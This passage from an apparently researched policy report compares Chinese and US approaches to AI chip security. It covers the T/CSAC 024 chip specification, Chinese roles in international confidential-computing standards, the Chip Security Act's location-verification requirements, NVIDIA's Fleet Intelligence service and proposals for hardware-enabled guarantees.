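| Firmware | Verified updates, recovery from damage, and no return to older versions | Verification at start-up, and protection from tampering while the chip runs |
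| Keys and cryptography | Protected storage on the chip, and a state certificate for cryptographic functions | A built-in root key that can protect models and datasets |
| Physical attacks | – | Resistance to side channels and to disturbances of voltage, clock frequency or temperature |
| Data in use | – | A hardware TEE |

The items that T/CSAC 024 requires would make a careless design more secure but would not keep a model secret from the server's operator. A chip can conform without a TEE, an identity certificate or verified start-up. The lack of a verified start-up requirement makes the standard weaker than TS 104 033, which requires secure boot for the platform.

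Some of the voluntary tests are demanding. In the side-channel test, the tester takes at least 100,000 measurements while the chip uses its root key. In the disturbance test, the tester tries at least 10,000 times to make the chip skip its start-up checks. The TEE test includes attempts to read memory through the operating system, through the software that runs virtual machines, or with a physical probe. Passing these tests would give buyers better evidence than a manufacturer's unsupported claim to have a TEE.

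The cryptography rule could matter most to foreign suppliers. The chip's cryptographic functions must meet at least level 1 of GM/T 0008-2012, a Chinese standard for security chips. To prove this, the manufacturer needs a certificate from the testing and certification centre of the State Cryptography Administration. This resembles the US rule on FIPS 140 certificates. T/CSAC 024 does not exclude foreign chips, but China has previously used cryptography rules to keep out foreign security chips.

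The 23 drafters include Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame, Iluvatar CoreX and Alibaba's chip company T-Head, but no foreign chip maker. China's main AI chip makers therefore helped choose which features to require. If some of their products lacked a TEE, they would have had a reason to leave it optional, but the Cybersecurity Association of China does not explain the choice. Large buyers such as Alibaba Cloud and China Mobile also took part. They could require their suppliers to meet the specification, much as Google and Microsoft can with Caliptra.

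### Remote control, hidden functions and location

T/CSAC 024 has no requirement on remote shutdown or location reporting, although it appeared four months after Chinese regulators questioned NVIDIA about such functions. Its closest requirement prohibits interfaces that bypass the chip's protections to reach its internal storage. To check this, the tester scans the chip for interfaces and tries to use them to obtain data or logs without authentication.

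A scan could reveal a debugging port that the manufacturer forgot to close. It would probably miss a function that stayed inactive until it received a secret command, because a scan finds only interfaces that the chip exposes. It also would not flag a shutdown command that required proper authentication, since the rule does not forbid one.

The specification leaves a similar gap for firmware updates. It requires the chip to check that an update is genuine, but an update from the manufacturer passes this check even if it adds location reporting. A buyer worried about the manufacturer, or about a government that can give the manufacturer orders, would have to inspect the firmware or control which updates the chip accepts, and the specification requires neither.

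### Chinese companies in international bodies

Chinese companies also write standards abroad. *TEEP Usecase for Confidential Computing in Network* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how to load programs and data into a TEE on a remote machine, using a protocol that the IETF is developing. Its four authors work for China Mobile, Huawei and the server maker Dawning. The draft is intended to have informational status, and this version expired in July 2026.

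The draft presents CSV, a TEE from the Chinese processor maker Hygon, as one option alongside technologies from Intel, AMD and Arm. It cites documentation for Huawei's Kunpeng servers as its source on Arm's TrustZone. It uses the Confidential Computing Consortium's definition, and its acknowledgments include participants in the consortium's technical council who gave comments. The draft therefore makes engineers outside China familiar with Chinese products, but it gives those products no technical advantage.

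Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, has been a member of the Confidential Computing Consortium and has worked through IEEE. The standard most often associated with it is IEEE 2952-2023, which sets requirements for TEE-based computing platforms, including isolation, compatibility and performance. IEEE (2023) names the working group's chair, Wenting Chang, but no companies, so it does not show how much Ant contributed. In AntTech's *What Does the New IEEE 3169‑2025 Standard Mean for Privacy‑Preserving Computation Security?*, Ant says it led a later standard that grades privacy technologies on five levels.

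Chinese organisations have a larger role at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. All three supporters listed in ITU's *Security requirements for Artificial Intelligence cloud platform* are Chinese: China Mobile, Beijing Jiaotong University and Pengcheng Labs. The work is due in September 2027. ITU's *Output* (2025) lists contacts from Korean and Japanese research institutes, as well as China Unicom and China Mobile, for a December 2025 proposal for guidelines on protecting language-model data with confidential computing.

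### Ordinary participation or national strategy?

The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), issued by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology with three other agencies, called for more than 50 new national and industry standards on AI by 2026, Chinese participation in writing at least 20 international ones, and more than 1,000 companies to promote and apply standards. The plan lists "safeguarding industrial security" among the purposes of standards. For AI chips, it calls for standards on architecture, instruction sets and a unified programming interface, which could make it easier to move software between Chinese chips.

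Some drafters also explicitly aim for self-reliance. A Beijing alliance for protecting critical infrastructure proposed a standard for confidential computing interfaces in *Autonomous and controllable cybersecurity technology* (2024). Its explanatory note cites "backdoors" in technology products and supply chains that China cannot control. The drafters include the Chinese processor maker Phytium and the operating-system company Kylin, both of which would gain if buyers replaced foreign products.

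But a government plan does not show that every contribution to standards serves that plan. Huawei and China Mobile sell or operate computing equipment, and they have the same commercial reasons as Intel or Google to influence how that equipment connects. MIIT says that companies should take the lead and respond to the market. Other governments have plans too, as Britain's AI security code shows.

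The texts on confidential computing fit the ordinary reading fairly well. Intel's Chinese subsidiary helped draft GB/T 45230, and the scoring system built on that standard rewards international algorithms. However, GB/T 45230 was already in force when ISO's *Cybersecurity — Confidential computing — Part 1* was still a draft. A finished national standard gives Chinese delegates a text to argue from, but they still have to persuade other countries, which they failed to do with WAPI.

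The chip specification fits the strategic reading better, since only Chinese organisations wrote it and it requires a certificate from a Chinese state body. It may do little to exclude foreign chips while it remains an association standard. That would change if state-owned data centres required it in their tenders and foreign manufacturers could not get the certificate or were unwilling to submit their designs for it.

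## Location checks on exported AI chips

China's chip specification has no rule about a chip's location. In December 2026, the US Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check that advanced AI chips sold abroad had not ended up in China or another restricted country. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement but does not specify a technical standard for meeting it. NVIDIA, which China had questioned in 2025 about hidden controls in its chips, had begun to require some foreign customers to use location software.

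### How a reply time limits distance

A chip's GPS position would be weak evidence. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that attackers can fake satellite signals, which often don't get through the walls of a data centre anyway. The main alternative measures time instead, and Brass and Aarne analysed it in 2024 in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a think-tank report. It relies on landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known locations:

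1. The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance from which the chip could have replied.

A ping, the short message used for this, crosses the internet at about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to an engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. In optical fibre that is about 200 km per millisecond, so

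maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds allows 5 in each direction, which puts a chip connected by fibre within about 1,000 km of the landmark. The chip is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines, and network equipment and the signing itself take time. A cheat could use radio signals instead, which travel at nearly the full speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km.

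Whether a location check is precise enough depends on what lies near the landmark. No part of mainland China is within 1,500 km of Singapore, so a quick reply to a landmark there is useful evidence that a chip is outside mainland China. Beijing is within 1,000 km of Seoul, so a reply showing only that a chip is within that distance of Seoul does not rule out Beijing.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that more landmarks give a better estimate because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Accuracy also depends on the landmarks' spacing. In the tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the method narrowed one GPU's position to 79 km where landmarks were dense, but another's only to 298 km where the nearest usable landmark was farther away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for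 Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the research centre CSET that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km). That is usually enough to identify a country, but not a building.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports Brass and Aarne's estimate that several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Advanced AI chips already contain unique cryptographic identities, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that manufacturers add the timing check through a firmware update.

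### What a ping cannot show

A quick reply shows that a chip is near the landmark. A slow reply does not show that it is far away, because the owner can delay the reply deliberately and congestion can delay it by accident. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline so that it never replies. The check therefore works mainly by letting honest owners clear themselves. The authorities then have to investigate the chips that reply slowly or not at all, which requires a list of the chips that should reply.

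The method also fails if someone copies the chip's private key. A computer next to the landmark could then answer for a chip on another continent. The thief needs the key itself because forwarding the challenge to the distant chip would noticeably delay the reply. Key theft is a serious concern for hardware that a smuggler has plenty of time to open. The TEE.fail attack obtained such keys from server processors, although its researchers did not test a location check.

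*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying chips by small physical differences between them, so that a stolen key would not be enough to impersonate a chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* combines such a fingerprint with the timing check, so it can be used on rented GPUs that offer no attestation. By the paper's own account, this method gives weaker guarantees than a cryptographic identity, and it is best suited to cooperative hosts.

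Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia without importing anything. A check also shows only where the chip is at that moment, so someone has to keep repeating it.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

Representative Bill Huizenga and seven colleagues introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce "to issue standards" for chip security mechanisms, according to its official title. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In June, Huizenga offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

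On 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence package, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her sources said the act had changed little in negotiations. Congress still had to vote on the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The June text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), sets this timetable:

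| Time after enactment | What the Commerce Department must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Start to assess possible mechanisms, their costs and incentives for industry to adopt them |
| 210 days | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for covered chips sent abroad |
| 2 years, then annually for three years | Report on whether stronger mechanisms are needed |

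If the act became law at the end of December 2026, the requirement would have to be in place by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The department would have up to two years after its assessment to impose them, and could decide not to.

The act covers chips and computers that are already under export control and are designed or marketed for data centres. It exempts ordinary central processors, most network switches and everything used inside the United States. Its duties apply to companies that design chips, such as NVIDIA and AMD, but not to contract manufacturers that only fabricate them.

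The Secretary of Commerce would choose the technical method after consulting the public and the departments of State, Defense and Energy. The text names no standards body. It allows four kinds of mechanism, and the Secretary can require different ones for different regions and companies:

- regular audits or stock counts at the customer's site
- regular "attestations" that every chip is accounted for
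- pings from a trusted landmark server
- anything else that, in the Secretary's judgement, gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The act uses "attestations" to mean formal confirmations from a company, not signed evidence from hardware. The company must normally have its headquarters in the United States, or be a subsidiary of one that does, and must keep continuous control of the chips. This could help American cloud companies abroad. Google or Microsoft might satisfy the rule by vouching for its own data centres, while a foreign competitor would need audits or pings unless the Secretary judged it reliable.

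The act would not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area, or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. It would not expressly forbid these features either, but a later Secretary who wanted one would need to find the authority elsewhere. The Secretary could waive the act's requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if other export powers have failed to deal with competing foreign chips.

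Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text requires "periodic" audits but not surprise visits, so a dishonest customer could prepare for them. Rehman also objects to the long deadlines. The March version quoted in the article required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". By June, the text required only what the department itself recommended, which gives the department more room to settle for a light requirement.

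The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Commerce Department would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. These employees would write rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate is therefore of little use for judging the cost of inspecting data centres around the world, much of which could fall on the companies.

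### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the act's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA seems to have been more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said the company's technical staff had told him that of course they could track the chips, but that NVIDIA never put this in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says working prototypes already exist on NVIDIA's H100.

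Both sides could be right, because they are answering different questions. Timing a reply from a cooperative customer is easy. It is much harder to make the check reliable against a smuggler with the chip, its firmware and plenty of time, and a prototype does not establish that reliability. The trade association's objection is stronger against a rule that treats a ping as proof of location than against one that uses pings to decide which sites to inspect.

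### A Commerce Department rule about users

Before Congress had finished, the Commerce Department issued a related rule that deals with remote use of chips, not their location. The interim rule, published on 16 November 2026, targets a loophole that let Chinese AI developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. NVIDIA stopped shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*.

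### China's questions about the H20

China reacted to the idea of location checks before any American rule required them. On 31 July 2025, about eleven weeks after Huizenga introduced his bill, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20. NVIDIA had designed this less powerful chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, but its announcement gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained any.

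NVIDIA denied that its products had backdoors, kill switches or spyware, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. Later in 2025, NVIDIA introduced software, optional for customers, that could report a chip's location. Wccftech reported that the software showed the country in which a GPU was running and that NVIDIA confirmed it had no kill switch.

The software does not contradict the denial, since a program the owner knowingly installs is different from a hidden control, but it would hardly reassure a suspicious government. Briefly reports that the location service needed no new hardware and relied on security functions present in NVIDIA's GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H20. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an ordinary chip needed only a software update to report its position.

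The dispute's effect on sales is hard to measure. Eastland reports that NVIDIA earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026, and told investors to expect nothing from China in future. The $2.4 billion figure does not isolate the H20, and US licensing rules, Chinese policy and competition from Chinese chip makers also affected sales then, so nobody can attribute a particular loss to the summons.

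Large Chinese companies also still seemed to want NVIDIA's products. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later halted shipments to China of the H200, a stronger chip than the H20. The approvals suggest that fear of hidden controls had not completely deterred these buyers, although completed sales would be stronger evidence.

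### From optional software to a condition of business

The location software became part of Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's free service for monitoring GPUs in data centres. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the service. These are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They would use it to show the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, which chips they had and where. The announcement came a day before NVIDIA's chief executive was due to answer questions in the House about chip smuggling.

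Each server runs a small open-source program that sends data about the machine to a service run by NVIDIA but cannot change the server's settings. GPUs from the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, also sign measurements of their firmware, which NVIDIA's attestation service compares with reference values every day or on request. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service infers location from server data and network delays. NVIDIA has not said exactly how it will verify location for government audits or when the requirement starts.

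Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation on Hopper GPUs, which include the H20 and H200, so its evidence is weakest for the main models in the dispute over exports to China. In November 2026 the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs, less than an eighth of the number the US government had approved for Chinese buyers alone.

NVIDIA makes the chip, writes the monitoring program, publishes the reference values and runs the service that checks them. It also profits from selling to the customers it monitors, so an export official may reasonably want a second source of evidence, such as landmark servers that the government controls. NVIDIA says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery, which would catch some of what the software misses.

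The company's requirement still shows how a voluntary feature can become a condition of business before any law or standard requires it. It could also influence the law, since with a year to choose a method, the Commerce Department might find it easiest to accept a tool that customers already use. That would suit NVIDIA, but AMD and smaller chip designers would have to build something equivalent or pay for more audits.

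### Would location checks help or hurt exports?

Supporters argue that better checks could allow more sales. The original U.S. House text said that detecting smuggling might permit more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to America's partners. The June version would require the Commerce Department to report any changes it recommends to let chips with security mechanisms go to more countries.

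US export controls block chip sales to whole countries, which stops harmless uses along with military ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that if the United States could verify what a buyer did with the chips, it might allow the harmless uses, and American companies could earn more. This would require evidence about the work a chip performs. Pinging a chip to check its location provides no such evidence, and Baker and colleagues find that on-chip methods for producing it still face unsolved technical problems.

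The argument also depends on the government approving more sales in return for location checks. The act requires a location-checking mechanism but does not require any additional approvals. The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to increase the number of licences that the department refuses. This is the best available forecast of the act's direct effect, and it suggests that exports are unlikely to grow, at least at first.

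Opponents worry that buyers will avoid a chip that a foreign government can locate, or might one day control. The H20 dispute shows that a government may voice this suspicion without evidence that such a feature exists. Buyers in friendly countries have less reason to expect sabotage, but they may still dislike sending data about their computers to an American company. The June text covers part of this problem by requiring the department to explain how the rules would work in countries with strict laws on privacy or local data storage.

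Research on trade finds modest gains from shared standards for ordinary goods and losses from restrictive national rules, so it does not directly support either side. A location requirement set by one government looks more like a restrictive rule, but a buyer who wants the best AI chips may have few alternatives. Foreign phone makers eventually accepted WAPI, which suggests that companies will tolerate an unwelcome security feature when it adds little cost and the market is valuable. The risk for American exporters grows as competing chips improve, which may be why the act has a competitiveness waiver.

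How much the buyer can inspect probably matters too. Open-source monitoring software lets a customer confirm which data leaves the building, but most firmware is closed. Caliptra can require the buyer's signature on updates, which would protect a cautious customer against an unwanted shutdown command but would also let a smuggler refuse the location update that an exporting government wants.

### The American AI Exports Program

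The US government was also trying to increase AI exports. A July 2025 executive order created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the packages it selects.

The order requires each package to include measures to secure its AI models and systems, and to comply with US export controls and end-user policies. It does not require a TEE, hardware attestation or a location check, so a group of suppliers could propose strong hardware protection or rely on ordinary cybersecurity.

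This makes the programme a possible route for a standard. The Commerce Department could prefer packages with attested hardware, which would reward suppliers that already sell it without forcing others to do so. The department would also have a reason to avoid unpopular features, because it would be promoting the same chips that the Chip Security Act requires it to monitor.

### Guarantees built into the hardware

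Some researchers want chips that can prove more than their location. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that observes the data and instructions going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that a model's training used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

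The design can also enforce rules. A chip could refuse to work unless it could show that it was near a trusted landmark, or if nobody had installed an approved update in the past three months. This is close to what China accused NVIDIA of hiding in the H20. Petrie and colleagues try to answer the objection by using open designs that every side can audit and by letting the parties decide who may change the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states acting together. That would be fairer than a switch held by one government, but rival states would first have to agree on the group and trust the factories.

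Building the hardware into chips would also take years. *Part II* of the same series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chip makers would need one to four years to add it to their leading designs. The new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Counting from the estimate's publication in April 2025, even the fastest case would end in late 2028. Petrie and Aarne wanted deployment by 2027, which would be possible only with add-on devices, firmware or software, which are quicker to introduce but easier to defeat.

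Petrie and colleagues expect demand for such hardware to come first from companies that want to protect their models and from US export controls. They cite the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which would have required extensive security measures at some foreign data centres running export-controlled models. The Commerce Department abandoned the framework that May, before the requirements took effect, so this source of demand disappeared.

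Advocates have also proposed writing tamper protection and attestation into export rules, government procurement and FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. All three could create demand without a new law for the whole market. But the advocates found no suitable standards for AI chips, and the existing documents support that finding. FIPS 140-3 does not cover a whole accelerator, and the SL5 draft does not specify a mechanism that a laboratory could test. T/CSAC 024 is the closest to a suitable standard, but the US government is unlikely to adopt a Chinese association's specification.

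An export official who wanted to require a tamper-resistant accelerator would have to define the attacker, the test and the pass mark from scratch. The Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department 270 days to publish its proposed rules. That is enough time for rules based on audits, company declarations and pings, but almost certainly not for a new accelerator certification scheme.
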